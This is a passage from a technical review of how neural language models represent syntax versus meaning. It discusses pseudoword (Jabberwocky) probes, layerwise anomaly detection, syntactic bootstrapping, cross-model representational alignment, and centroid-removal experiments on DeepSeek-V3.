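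Human reading times fit the model only loosely. The Bramble network's long settling times at syntactic errors are consistent with readers looking back, but Tabor and Hutchins were unsure whether the network could also explain how quickly people detect those errors.

### Where the line falls

Tabor and Hutchins also plotted the Bramble network's states along the two directions of greatest variation, which together accounted for 87 percent of the total. Nouns, verbs and periods occupied separate regions. These regions contained smaller clusters, some syntactic, such as subjects and objects, and some semantic, such as edible and inedible things. Tabor and Hutchins had not worked out the basis of other clusters.

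States from normal sentences lay along what looked like one connected structure. Most selectional and subcategorization violations also ended on it, though the selectional violations often ended in different places from normal sentences. Errors in the sequence of word categories, such as "see dog dog", generally led to stable states elsewhere. The plot therefore shows a difference in kind between category-sequence errors and the other two types, although linguists usually group subcategorization errors with syntax. Tabor and Hutchins acknowledge this mismatch and suggest that subcategorization covers larger classes in natural language than in their small grammar.

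That explanation would be more convincing if a larger grammar had moved the boundary. The labels for the test sentences came from linguistic theory, and the network's states matched them in one respect but not another.

The word "semantic" also has a narrow meaning in all these simulations, where it refers only to rules about which nouns go with which verbs. An earlier paper, *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language* (Rohde and Plaut, 1997), lists such rules in full. Only dogs bark, humans and cats sing, and humans can walk only dogs. When "eat" has an object, the subject must be an animal and the object must be human. A network trained on this language would learn that animals eat people and would assign a low probability to a boy eating a cat. We could swap "dog" and "girl" throughout the rules without making them any harder to learn.

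The distances are therefore further evidence for the profile hypothesis. One hidden layer can represent both coarse and fine patterns of co-occurrence, and violating a coarse pattern has a different average effect from violating a fine one. Like Elman's corpus, these simulations cannot test the meaning hypothesis.

### The same question in larger models

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *How is BERT surprised?*, asked a similar question about three language models, including RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. These models have 12 layers above the input, so grammatical and semantic violations might differ in where they appear as well as in how far they move a state. Li and colleagues first recorded the activation vectors for 1,000 ordinary sentences. For a new vector **y** at a given layer, they then measured the distance

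$$d=\sqrt{(\mathbf{y}-\boldsymbol{\mu})^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbf{y}-\boldsymbol{\mu})}$$

Here **μ** is the average of the ordinary vectors and Σ describes how they vary. A step of a given length counts for more in directions where the ordinary vectors vary little. Tabor and Hutchins had instead measured the distance to the nearest familiar state.

*Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) reports that grammatical errors in the form of a word, such as "The cats won't eating the food", stood out at layers 3 and 4 of RoBERTa. Selectional violations, which are semantic errors such as "The cats won't bake the food", stood out mostly at layer 9 and above. Sentences that were only implausible, such as one in which a customer serves a waitress, did not stand out at any layer.

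Li and colleagues also point out that one set of selectional violations, with sentences such as "The pilot amazed the airplane", stood out in early layers, as grammatical errors did. The breadth of the classes does not obviously explain this exception. "Amaze" broadly requires an animate object, but several of the sets that stood out in later layers also depended on animacy. They also note that linguists have no widely accepted criterion for separating ungrammatical sentences from semantically odd ones. The layers can therefore be compared only with categories that researchers have chosen in advance.

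Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, looked for components that detect violations in six models with up to 9 billion weights. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. For each of BLiMP's 13 grammatical phenomena, they set to zero the features that were more active on the ungrammatical sentences. Removing a true detector should make ungrammatical sentences more probable, leave grammatical ones nearly unchanged, and affect the ungrammatical ones more. Only one phenomenon in one model, GPT-2, passed all three tests with statistical significance.

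Hardy and Padó acknowledge that the features may exist in a form that the method missed. Still, the result does not support the idea that these models contain a separate grammar checker. Information about grammatical violations was mixed with whatever else made a sentence more or less probable.

### Grammar as evidence for meaning

Research on how children learn verbs gives a reason to doubt that grammatical and semantic explanations of a cluster are always rivals, as this report has treated them so far.

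A child might learn "cat" by noticing that people say it when a cat is around. That method works badly for verbs. *The Structural Sources of Verb Meaning Revisited* (Zhu, McCoy and Frank, 2025) gives the example "Let's see if Granny's home!", which somebody might say while reaching for a phone. Nothing in the scene shows what "see" means. Two verbs with different meanings, such as "chase" and "flee", can also describe the same event.

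In 1990, the psychologist Lila Gleitman proposed that children also use the grammar around a verb to learn its meaning, an idea known as syntactic bootstrapping. A verb followed by a clause, such as "if Granny's home", may describe a state of mind. In "Abigail blicks Betty", "blicks" probably describes something Abigail does to Betty. The verb in "Abigail and Betty blick" is less likely to have that kind of meaning. Letitia Naigles found that children of about two linked new verbs in sentences like "Abigail blicks Betty" with actions such as one person pushing another into a squat, and new verbs in sentences like "Abigail and Betty blick" with actions such as waving an arm.

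Adults also benefit from grammatical clues. Jane Gillette and colleagues showed people silent videos of mothers playing with their children and asked them to guess a word that the mothers had said. People identified 45 percent of the nouns but only 15 percent of the verbs. With only grammatical information, they identified 51.7 percent of the verbs. Verbs such as "want" and "see" were among the hardest to guess from video and the easiest to guess from grammar.

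If verbs with similar grammatical surroundings tend to have similar meanings, a cluster that reflects grammar can also carry information about meaning. Calling the cluster "merely syntactic" may therefore identify its cause correctly but overlook that information. But Naigles's children saw scenes, and grammar helped them choose which action the verb described. A network trained only on text has the grammatical clue but no scenes to apply it to.

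### Removing word order or companions

Zhu and colleagues tested whether language models rely on grammar in a similar way. They trained small RoBERTa-style and GPT-2-style models on about 10 million tokens of speech to children, and on two altered versions of the same text. One version replaced the nouns, adjectives and adverbs around the main verb with others of the same word class, so "you can eat your supper when it's cooked" became "you can eat your one when it's built". The other scrambled the words within each sentence, giving "can when cooked eat it's your you supper".

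Every model was tested on normal sentences. The RoBERTa models had to fill in a missing verb, and the GPT-2 models had to give the original sentence a higher probability than a copy with a different verb of similar frequency. Both alterations reduced accuracy, but scrambling reduced it more. In GPT-2, scrambling lowered accuracy by 5 percentage points for physical verbs such as "push" and by 9 points for mental verbs such as "think", which fits the human results.

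Scrambling may simply destroy more information than replacing words does. To check this, Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment with nouns. Replacing the words around a noun did more damage than scrambling, the reverse of the earlier result. They conclude that models depend more on syntax for verbs and more on co-occurring words for nouns.

The reversal is good evidence that scrambling is not always the more harmful change, but the tests leave the cause of the reversal unclear. One item compares "if you don't want a new mother you better be good" with versions that have "push" or "listen" in place of "want". "Push a new mother" is grammatical but odd, while "listen a new mother" is ungrammatical. A model could reject the second using only the fact that "listen" takes no direct object. In the noun example, "wave", "motor", "bite" and "turkey" replace "beach" after "down the", and all of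 them fit grammatically. The verb test may therefore depend more on subcategorization (which objects and clauses a verb takes) than the noun test does, which would produce the same reversal. Using only replacement verbs that take the same kinds of object and clause as the original would remove much of this problem.

Another result fits syntactic bootstrapping less well. The number of noun phrases around a verb is an important clue to its meaning, so Zhu and colleagues expected models to learn verbs better if scrambling kept noun phrases whole. Keeping them whole made no real difference for verbs, although it helped with nouns.

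Zhu and colleagues state that they use distribution as a proxy for meaning, citing Harris and Firth. Their study therefore shows which parts of a verb's profile a model needs to predict the verb. The profile hypothesis and the meaning hypothesis differ on whether predicting a verb successfully amounts to knowing its meaning, and using distribution as a proxy means assuming an answer.

Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2026), in *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, repeated the verb experiment with GPT-2 models and added adult conversation, general written English and Wikipedia. Scrambling reduced accuracy more than replacement did in all four kinds of text. For speech to children, scrambling lowered accuracy by 13 points from 92.9 percent. Guessing would score 50 percent, so the models kept about 70 percent of their advantage over chance without any useful word order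 in training. Knowing which words occur together in a sentence, regardless of order, is evidently enough for much of the task.

The comparison was uneven, though, because replacement changed only 10.3 percent of the words in speech to children, while scrambling can move nearly every word in a sentence. Replacement did more damage in the written texts, where it changed about a quarter of the words.

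Padovani and colleagues also tested the models during training. After one pass through the speech to children, accuracy was almost 80 percent on the verb test but below 60 percent on a test of subject-verb agreement. They describe this as meaning emerging before syntax, but agreement is only one part of grammar. A model could learn early that "listen" has no direct object and still make agreement mistakes after "the painter in front of the waiters".

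Padovani and colleagues then tested models on verbs from a different kind of text, and accuracy was high only when the training and test texts were of the same kind. They take this as a sign that the models had learned real patterns of verb use in each kind of text, rather than a quirk of the test. It also suggests that what the models learned about a verb depended heavily on the words it usually appears with. Unfamiliar vocabulary probably explains part of the drop, but a person who learned "sit" at home would normally recognize it in a newspaper.

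## Giving trained language models sentences made of pseudowords

Consistent renaming and within-category shuffling both change the text a network learns from. A researcher can instead train the model on real English, from which it learns that "the" comes before nouns and that people eat bread, and then test it on a sentence such as "The blick was zorping the mips". "Blick" is a pseudoword, a string that looks like a word of the language but has no dictionary meaning. A grammatical sentence whose content words are pseudowords is called a Jabberwocky sentence.

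A network trained on the renamed corpus could learn that "blick" appears near the words that usually surround "dog". Here the model never saw "blick" in training, so its response to the word must come from the rest of the sentence or from the word's spelling. If its hidden layers respond to a Jabberwocky sentence much as they do to an ordinary one, the model did not need familiar content words to produce that response. But this inference holds only if the pseudowords give no hint of meaning, and they usually give some.

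### How researchers make the sentences

Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, started from a database of 358,534 one-syllable English pseudowords. They took a subset that an earlier researcher had checked by hand for plausibility, then added regular endings by rule to get 1,361 different words. In sentences from a treebank, a collection of text annotated with its grammatical structure, they replaced a real word whenever they had a pseudoword with the same detailed grammatical tag. Each sentence kept its structure, so the original annotation was still correct.

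Some real content words probably remained in the pseudoword sentences. The verb tags Maudslay and Cotterell list cover infinitives, present-tense forms and "-ing" forms but no past tenses, so many sentences about past events may have kept their real verbs.

Other researchers use Wuggy, a program that takes a real word and generates pseudowords that resemble it and follow the spelling patterns of its language. Hashemzadeh, Kaufeld and colleagues (2020) used it on Dutch sentences in *From Language to Language-ish*, turning "Lange mannen bouwen huisjes" ("tall men build houses") into "Lalve wanzen botren raasjes".

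*Neural reality of argument structure constructions* (2022) put random real words, rather than invented strings, into fixed templates, giving sentences such as "She traded her the epicenter". This avoided tokens the model had not met in training, which might make its behavior unstable. The test then measured the distance from the activation vector for "traded" to those of four typical verbs, only one of which suits the construction. The drawback is that "traded", as a real word, already has its own distributional profile.

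### Clues that survive the replacement

A Jabberwocky sentence still has some meaning because its function words and endings carry information. In "He dwushed a ghanc zawk", "he" suggests a male person or animal, "-ed" suggests a past action, and "a" suggests that a zawk is something one can count. A child can similarly learn something about blicking from "Abigail blicks Betty". *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) reports that large language models can often make sense of text in which nonsense strings replace most or all of the content words. One model output for the "zawk" sentence was "He dragged a spare chair". Nothing in the original five words indicates a chair rather than a table, so getting that right takes clues from surrounding text or a lucky guess.

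In the Dutch example, "raasjes" keeps the ending of "huisjes", which marks a plural diminutive, so a Dutch speaker can tell that raasjes are several small things. The rest of the spelling may also reveal the original word. Hashemzadeh and colleagues considered this possibility because their network, an LSTM, read words letter by letter. They measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a predictor is choosing among. The network's perplexity was 318 when it read real sentences and 325 when it read the Jabberwocky versions and had to predict the *real* next word. For scrambled lists of the real words, it was 1,008.

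The real content words may have helped little, since all 80 sentences had the same grammatical pattern and very short clauses. Or the network may have partly recovered the real words from their altered spellings. Hashemzadeh and colleagues doubted the second explanation because the network's states matched recordings of brain activity for Jabberwocky sentences but not for the scrambled lists, where every word was intact. However, they could not rule out the simpler explanation that some of the match came from word position, since a classifier could use the network's states to tell which of two words came earlier in a sentence 80 percent of the time.

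Large language models usually read word pieces rather than letters. A program called a tokenizer splits text into strings that are common in a large corpus. Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudowords as probes*, show that some Italian pseudowords split into pieces that hint at a meaning and others do not. The tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o splits "mesetta" into "mes" and "etta", and "-etta" is a real Italian diminutive. It splits "silargloipe" into "sil", "arg", "lo" and "ipe", which offer no obvious clue. Elman's network had never received the code for "zog", whereas a language model already has a vector for each piece of "mesetta", shaped by all the real words that contain that piece.

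Letter patterns suggest meanings to people. In an earlier experiment that Chen and colleagues reuse, 60 Italian speakers saw a real word, such as "alcolismo" (alcoholism), and chose which of two pseudowords was closer to it in meaning. The speakers' choices matched those of fastText, a system that builds a vector for any string from its overlapping letter sequences, 66.3 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

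Chen and colleagues gave the same task to five language models, with two prompts each. The models agreed with people 48.5 to 58.8 percent of the time, and only one of the ten results was reliably above chance. That result came from Minerva-7B, the only model trained with Italian as a primary language. The models did better when matching a pseudoword to one of two real words. On that task, GPT-4o reached 59.7 percent and fastText reached 58.1 percent.

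These models picked up little from spelling, which is somewhat reassuring for anyone who uses pseudowords to remove meaning. But four of the five had trained mostly on English. The test also required an explicit choice, and a hint from a word piece could shift a model's activation vectors without changing its answer.

### A test of grammar that picked up meaning

Maudslay and Cotterell made their pseudoword sentences to check a common inference from probes, which are small models trained to predict a chosen property from another model's activation vectors. When a probe could recover grammatical structure from BERT's vectors, people often concluded that BERT had learned syntax.

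The structure in question is a tree that links each word to the word it depends on. In "the dog chased the cat", the links are the–dog, dog–chased, chased–cat and the–cat. The syntactic distance between two words is the number of links between them, so "dog" and "cat" are two steps apart. One of the two probes, the structural probe, learns a table of weights *B* that makes distances between activation vectors match these counts:

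$$d(i,j)=\lVert B(\mathbf{h}_i-\mathbf{h}_j)\rVert^2$$

One probe's score is the rank correlation between predicted and true distances. The other, the perceptron probe, learns distances whose shortest connecting tree matches the correct tree. Its score is the percentage of links it gets right.

These scores need baselines because simple guesses do well. Linking each word to the next gets three of the four links right in "the dog chased the cat". Maudslay and Cotterell used this rule as one baseline and the most common tree for each sentence length as another. They also probed fastText vectors combined with each word's position, which contain no information about the other words in the sentence.

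The probes were trained on ordinary sentences, using vectors from BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and tested on ordinary and Jabberwocky sentences with identical syntax trees. A probe that relied only on grammar should have scored the same on both. Instead, the perceptron probe scored an average of 15.4 percentage points lower on the Jabberwocky sentences across the three models. BERT still scored 20.4 points higher than the fastText baseline.

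The results were worse with the structural probe. BERT's lead over the most-common-tree baseline shrank by 53 percent, from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's shrank from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 obtained by linking neighboring words.

Meaning could help a probe find a sentence's tree. In "she ate the soup with a spoon", the spoon goes with the eating, while in "she ate the soup with croutons", the croutons go with the soup. A probe can learn such associations from ordinary text and use them to place the links between words. As in the priming test that Kodner and Gupta examined, meaning was mistaken for grammar. The worry about Elman's clusters is the reverse, that word order was mistaken for meaning.

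The example also shows that some loss is unavoidable. "She zorped the mip with a blick" has two possible trees, but only the original sentence's tree counts as correct, so even a perfect parser would sometimes choose the other.

Maudslay and Cotterell draw no conclusion about what BERT or the other models have learned. The probes were trained on text that contained semantic cues, so the lower scores could reflect a weakness in the probes. A fairer test would also train the probes on Jabberwocky sentences, but Maudslay and Cotterell didn't have enough pseudowords. They add that even a near-perfect score would not show that a model had learned syntax in depth, because these trees leave out the direction and type of each link. A five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees of this kind, compared with just over a billion when the links have directions and 36 possible labels.

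Another reason for caution about the 15.4 points is that replacing "devour" with "zorp" removes the word's meaning, but also the grammatical fact that it needs an object, and introduces unfamiliar word pieces. The stricter real-word replacements in *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* kept more of this grammatical information. With those replacements, the share of English words that a probe of a multilingual version of BERT attached correctly fell only 3.8 points, from 74.2 percent. The probes and models differ, so the two losses are not directly comparable. But the probe did worse when the replacements matched only in part of speech, which suggests that part of the loss on nonsense comes from missing grammatical information about particular words.

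Disabling parts of a model gives evidence about what the model itself uses, which a probe's score does not. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) used this method to identify the units that matter when a model processes grammar based on nested phrases, as opposed to made-up rules based on word position. The units found with English sentences overlapped substantially with those found with Jabberwocky sentences. One hypothesis had been that the English units would have little effect on Jabberwocky, because Jabberwocky sentences raise activity in the brain's language regions less than natural sentences do. The overlap suggests that much of the model's processing of grammar does not depend on familiar content words.

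### When different models agree about nonsense

Researchers also use pseudowords to study similarities between models. Two separately trained models may arrange sentences in the same way because both represent the sentences' meanings, but there could be other reasons. In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) tested how much of this similarity remains when the meaning is removed. They used 16 models, ranging from BERT to Llama and Mistral models with about 7 billion weights.

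Two models may have different numbers of hidden units, so their vectors cannot be compared directly. Wu and Khosla compared distances instead. For each sentence *x*ᵢ, they averaged a model's activation vectors over all the tokens, using the next-to-last layer. The distance between two sentences in model *A* is then

$$D^A_{ij}=1-r\big(f_A(x_i),f_A(x_j)\big)$$

where *f*_A(*x*ᵢ) is the averaged vector and *r* is the ordinary correlation between two lists of numbers. They did the same for model *B* and calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of distances:

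$$\text{alignment}(A,B)=\rho\big(\{D^A_{ij}\}_{i<j},\{D^B_{ij}\}_{i<j}\big)$$

Suppose the three pairs formed from three sentences have distances of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 in one model and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, respectively, in the other. The alignment is 1 because both models rank the pairs in the same order. An alignment of 0 means one model's ranking doesn't help predict the other's.

The researchers started with 750 sentences written by people and made several altered versions of each. In the Jabberwocky version, they replaced the content words with pseudowords generated by the program Wuggy. The word lists contained only the real content words, in random order, and the nonword lists contained only the pseudowords, also in random order.

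| Input to both models | Familiar content words | Sentence structure | Average alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural sentences | yes | yes | highest, above about 0.48 |
| Sentences with one pseudoword | all but one | yes | about 0.48 |
| Word lists | yes | no | 0.38 |
| Jabberwocky sentences | no | yes | 0.34 |
| Nonword lists | no | no | 0.31 |

A list of nonwords has no grammar or meaning, yet the alignment between models was still 0.31. An alignment of that size is therefore no evidence that two models share meanings. Wu and Khosla conclude that shared geometry is not the same as shared interpretation.

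Some of the agreement may come from how the researchers made the lists. At test time, they replaced each real word with the same pseudoword throughout. Two sentences that mention a dog therefore become lists that share a pseudoword, and almost any model will place lists with a string in common closer together. Differences in length could have a similar effect, since the 750 sentences came from seven collections that probably differ in both length and vocabulary. Running the lists through untrained copies of the models would show how much of the 0.31 requires any learning.

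Compared with nonword lists, familiar words alone raise alignment by 0.07 and sentence structure alone raises it by 0.03. If these effects simply added up, alignment on natural sentences would be 0.41, but it exceeds 0.48. This comparison is only a rough guide because correlations need not add up, but it suggests that familiar words in a familiar arrangement increase agreement between the models by more than the two separate effects combined. The advantage of natural sentences was also larger in later layers than in the first.

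That extra agreement could reflect meaning, or it could arise because all the models trained on large amounts of similar text, in which the same words appear together. Both the meaning hypothesis and the profile hypothesis predict that agreement will fall when pseudowords break up familiar combinations, so the result doesn't favor either one.

Similar overall geometry in two models is also weak evidence that their small clusters match. Both models may place sentences about cooking far from sentences about football but group the cooking sentences differently. When Wu and Khosla compared models on two collections of web text, the alignment over all pairs of sentences was about 0.53. It fell to about 0.10 when they kept only pairs in which one sentence was among the other's nearest half a percent in either model. Looking only at close pairs can itself lower a correlation, but Wu and Khosla constructed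 an example in which local alignment was higher than overall alignment, so their measure doesn't always produce this drop.

### Following rules for an invented language

Jabberwocky tests give a model nonsense as input. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) instead asked models to write nonsense. They described the rules of invented languages in plain English, gave no examples, and checked whether the models' output followed the rules. The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues. Zimmerman and colleagues use it for the strong claim that superficial patterns, such as which symbols tend to follow which, explain everything a language model does.

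They tested GPT-4o, OLMo, a Llama model without instruction training, and a Qwen model with and without a step for working through a problem before answering. Each produced 50 outputs per task, and the tasks came in three families:

- Stories. One prompt asked for an ordinary English story. A second listed rare letter pairs but still asked for ordinary English. A third presented the same letter pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it.
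- Double verbs. The model had to add an irrelevant verb beside each main verb and mark it with "-qw". A second version stressed that the added verb should be unrelated in meaning to the first.
- Translation. The model had to translate between invented systems under about 15 rules for vocabulary, tense and word order. A harder version had about 17 rules, and its correct answers shared no characters with the prompt.

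In GPT-4o's stories, the median share of rare letter pairs was zero for the first prompt, 0.2 percent for the second and 57 percent for the third. Including the letter pairs in the prompt was evidently not enough to make the model use them. Llama's outputs for the second and third prompts did not reliably differ. In the double-verb task, every model's paired verbs were less similar in meaning under the second version.

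The models differed most on translation. On the harder version, when Qwen used its working-out step, its translations had a median similarity of 0.65 to the correct answers, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored zero. Some of Qwen's translations were exactly correct.

Zimmerman and colleagues argue that the correct outputs would be very improbable given ordinary text, so a model relying on superficial patterns should not produce them. Because the models moved toward these outputs anyway, Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that the models must have represented what the instructions asked for. They call this "meaning-mediated abstraction", using the term for how the models function, and do not claim that the models understand as people do.

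The story task gives this argument limited support because its score counts letter pairs. A model that strung the listed pairs together at random would score highly without telling a story. The translation task also uses a weak baseline, random strings. All the models beat it on the easier version, but so would a program that looked up each word in the list of rules and ignored tense and word order. Scoring such a program would show how much of the similarity requires more than word substitution.

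The exact translations are much harder to dismiss, because a model is very unlikely to get every word, tense and possessive right by chance. Zimmerman and colleagues also searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from their prompts and answers, and found only one, which appeared in unrelated contexts. The strong parrot claim therefore looks false, at least for Qwen.

The correct answer doesn't show that Qwen used meaning in the sense of the third hypothesis. By the renaming argument, a copy of Qwen trained and instructed entirely in renamed tokens would be just as likely to answer correctly, provided that the model meets the argument's conditions. The ability must therefore come from how tokens are arranged in the training text. A table of each word's neighbors could not produce the answer, so the model has learned something far more abstract. But the experiment cannot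 show whether that abstraction includes anything about the world beyond the text.

Zimmerman and colleagues accept much of this. They say that nearly everything in their study could count as pattern matching if patterns can be abstract enough, and that statistical learning can produce the abstractions they describe. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas attribute a model's ability to make sense of Jabberwocky text to pattern matching. The two papers use opposing labels, but their disagreement is partly about how abstract a pattern must be to count as "meaning".

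Both kinds of evidence also come from outputs, while the dispute over clusters concerns hidden layers. The translation task could be adapted to study hidden layers because "-qw" marks the past tense in one of its systems and the future in the other. A researcher could give a model the same invented sentence twice, changing only the rule for "-qw" in the instructions, and record the activation vector at that ending. If the vector moved toward the vectors of English past-tense verbs under one rule and English future forms under the other, the model would be representing the role assigned to "-qw" and not just its spelling or its neighbors in the sentence.

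## Comparing sentences that share structure with sentences that share meaning

Researchers can avoid the side effects of pseudowords by using ordinary sentences and matching them in two ways. One set shares a grammatical structure and differs in content. The other shares its content and differs in structure. Here is an invented example of each kind of match:

| Match | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Starting sentence | The old baker sold a loaf to the nurse. |
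| Same structure, different content | The young pilot sent a map to the judge. |
| Same content, different structure | It was from the elderly baker that the nurse bought her bread. |

The starting sentence should lie closer to the one about the pilot if the hidden layer mostly reflects grammatical slots, and closer to the one about buying bread if it mostly reflects content. A layer may well reflect both, so the more useful experiments measure how much each contributes to the distance between sentences.

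The design tests the slot hypothesis directly. It is less effective at distinguishing the profile hypothesis from the meaning hypothesis, because sentences with the same content also tend to use words that appear near the same other words. "Loaf" and "bread" both occur near "baker" in ordinary text, so a network that had learned only profiles could still group the two bakery sentences together.

### One vector for structure, another for content

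In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) used this design on DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion weights. They repeated the main tests on two smaller models, Qwen2-7b and Gemma3-12b.

The comparison used about 2,100 English sentences of six to ten words, which a chatbot wrote to fit 96 templates. A template is a sequence of part-of-speech tags. "We must carefully observe the rules", for example, has a pronoun, a modal verb, an adverb, a verb, a determiner and a plural noun. Chatbots then wrote a "syntax twin" for each sentence, with the same template and an unrelated meaning, such as "We can barely see the stars". They also wrote a paraphrase with a different structure, such as "The rules must be followed with care". A sentence and its twin shared about 10 percent of their words on average. Paraphrases were allowed to share up to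 65 percent of their words with the original.

Tags are only a rough guide to structure, because they do not show whether a phrase such as "with a spoon" modifies the verb or the noun before it. Acevedo and colleagues checked examples from every template and found that each template usually corresponded to a single structure.

To isolate what matched sentences have in common, they averaged the sentences' activation vectors. They call the result a centroid. The syntactic centroid **S**ᵢ of sentence *i* is the average over the *N* twins that share its template. The semantic centroid **T**ᵢ is the average over translations of the sentence into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish:

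$$\mathbf{S}_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\alpha}\mathbf{s}_i^{\alpha},\qquad \mathbf{T}_i=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{\gamma}\mathbf{t}_i^{\gamma}$$

The twins have unrelated meanings, so averaging them should roughly cancel the meanings and leave the shared structure. The translations differ in grammar and vocabulary, so averaging them should mostly keep the content. Tony Plate objected that the averaging in Elman's analysis could create similarity. Here the averaging is deliberate, and the sentence under test never contributes to its own centroid.

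The next step removes a centroid's direction from the sentence's vector **X**ᵢ:

$$\mathbf{X}'_i=\mathbf{X}_i-c_i\,\mathbf{S}_i,\qquad\text{where}\quad c_i=\frac{\mathbf{S}_i\cdot\mathbf{X}_i}{\mathbf{S}_i\cdot\mathbf{S}_i}$$

The number *c*ᵢ measures how far the sentence's vector extends along the centroid, as a multiple of the centroid's length. Suppose the sentence's vector is (0.8, 0.6) and the centroid is (2, 0). Then *c*ᵢ is 1.6/4, or 0.4, so the formula subtracts (0.8, 0) and leaves (0, 0.6). The result has no component along the centroid, whatever the centroid's length.

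Subtracting the whole centroid would be simpler but misleading. If a sentence and its paraphrase had almost no component along some direction, subtracting the same vector from both would give them a shared one. Acevedo and colleagues tried this with the vector for a Spanish translation, which produced a strong false similarity.

### Measuring similarity through neighbors

They did not simply measure the distance between a sentence and its twin. They asked whether the originals and the twins have the same arrangement. Take one original sentence and find its nearest neighbor among the other originals. Then take the twins of those two sentences and check how close they are, compared with the other twins. If *r*ᵢⱼ is the rank of sentence *j* among the neighbors of sentence *i*, and *A* and *B* are the two sets, the similarity is

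$$1-\frac{1}{N_s^2}\left(\sum_{i,j:\,r^A_{ij}=1}r^B_{ij}+\sum_{i,j:\,r^B_{ij}=1}r^A_{ij}\right)$$

where *N*ₛ is the number of sentences in each set. When the arrangements have nothing to do with each other, the neighbor's twin falls halfway down the list on average and the score is 0. When nearest neighbors always match, the score is almost exactly 1. With 2,000 sentences, an average rank of 300 gives 0.7, so even a high score allows a lot of disagreement about who is closest to whom.

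A sentence has one vector per token, and these vectors can be combined by concatenation or averaging. Concatenation joins the vectors for the last few tokens end to end, which preserves their order, while averaging them discards most of it. The syntactic tests used the last six tokens, and the semantic tests used the last three.

### What each layer showed

Structural similarity was high throughout DeepSeek-V3. The score between originals and syntax twins was above 0.7 at every layer with concatenated tokens, and lower but still above 0.4 with averaged tokens.

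The high score in the first layers probably doesn't require much analysis of the sentence. If each word's vector indicates its word class, then joining the vectors end to end will make two sentences with the same template match position by position, noun with noun and verb with verb. This can happen even if the model has not yet represented how the phrases relate to each other.

Removing each sentence's own syntactic centroid removed much of this similarity. As a control, Acevedo and colleagues removed the centroid of a random different template. With averaged tokens, the control reduced the similarity less at every layer. With concatenated tokens, it reduced the similarity less in the first and last layers but had a surprisingly strong effect in the middle layers, which they could not explain. The evidence that the centroid captures a sentence's particular structure is therefore weaker in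 those middle layers.

By contrast, the similarity between paraphrases was low in the early layers, peaked in the central ones and fell again only at the last layer. Averaging the tokens raised it, presumably because paraphrases order their words differently. Removing the semantic centroids reduced it sharply, mostly in the central layers, while removing the centroids of unrelated sentences had less effect. The pattern was broadly the same in Qwen2-7b, but in Gemma3-12b the similarity peaked earlier and then dipped.

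Shared words could explain some of the similarity between paraphrases but are unlikely to explain most of it, because the scores for English sentences and their translations rose and fell in a similar way and were slightly higher than those for English paraphrases.

The central layers therefore group sentences by something other than grammatical slots, which is good evidence against the slot hypothesis for those layers. The profile hypothesis is still possible, because models trained on renamed copies of English aligned the two vocabularies without a dictionary, largely from token order. Matching profiles across languages might also help align real translations.

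### Removing one and measuring the other

The two kinds of information might still depend on each other. Acevedo and colleagues tested this by removing the semantic centroid and measuring structural similarity, then doing the reverse.

Removing content barely changed the similarity between sentences that share structure, and the small effect was about the same when the centroids came from unrelated sentences. Removing structure noticeably lowered the similarity between paraphrases, especially in the central layers, and lowered it more than removing the structure of a random template did. The paper concludes that syntactic information is easier to isolate than semantic information, and attributes this to meaning depending partly on structure. For example, removing a noun's position relative to the verb also removes some information about the noun's role.

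They also tried two more direct tests. In one, a linear classifier had to identify a sentence's template. In the other, they checked whether a sentence's paraphrase was among the three closest by cosine. The table gives the best score from any layer of DeepSeek-V3:

| Removed from the sentence's vector | Template identified | Paraphrase in the closest three |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% | 85% |
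| Its own semantic centroid | 85% | 66% |
| Its own syntactic centroid | 10% | 90% |
| An unrelated semantic centroid | 85% | 83% |
| A random syntactic centroid | 81% | 85% |

Here the two kinds of information look almost independent, and removing structure made paraphrases slightly easier to find. The same happened in Gemma3-12b, where the share rose from 55 to 64 percent. These results fit poorly with the claim that removing structure damages meaning. The two measures may disagree because they test different things. Removing structure should make a paraphrase easier to find because unrelated sentences with the same template no longer look as similar. The neighbor measure also depends on how all the other sentences are arranged, and some of that arrangement could come from structure. The asymmetry therefore holds on one measure but has not yet been shown to be general in these models.

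The drop to 10 percent may also overstate how much information about the template was removed. The classifier had learned from unaltered vectors, and the researchers removed the average for the correct template, which is close to what the classifier used to identify that template. A new classifier trained on the altered vectors might still identify the template from other traces.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for the same separation without averaging. They trained a linear map to split each vector into three blocks of numbers: one in which paraphrases lie close together, one in which sentences with the same template lie close together, and one for everything else. They then searched for matches among new sentences and scored each block by its advantage over the other:

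$$S_1=1-\frac{b}{a}$$

Here *a* is the share of structural matches that the syntactic block retrieves, and *b* is the share that the semantic block retrieves. The score for content, *S*₂, has the same form. A score of 1 means only the intended block retrieves any matches.

One model scored 0.33 for structure and 0.16 for content when the map could only sort the existing hidden units into groups. Allowing the map to mix the units as well raised the scores to 0.94 and 0.66. Structure and content therefore occupy fairly separate directions, but single units do not specialize in one or the other, so inspecting them one at a time would not reveal the separation.

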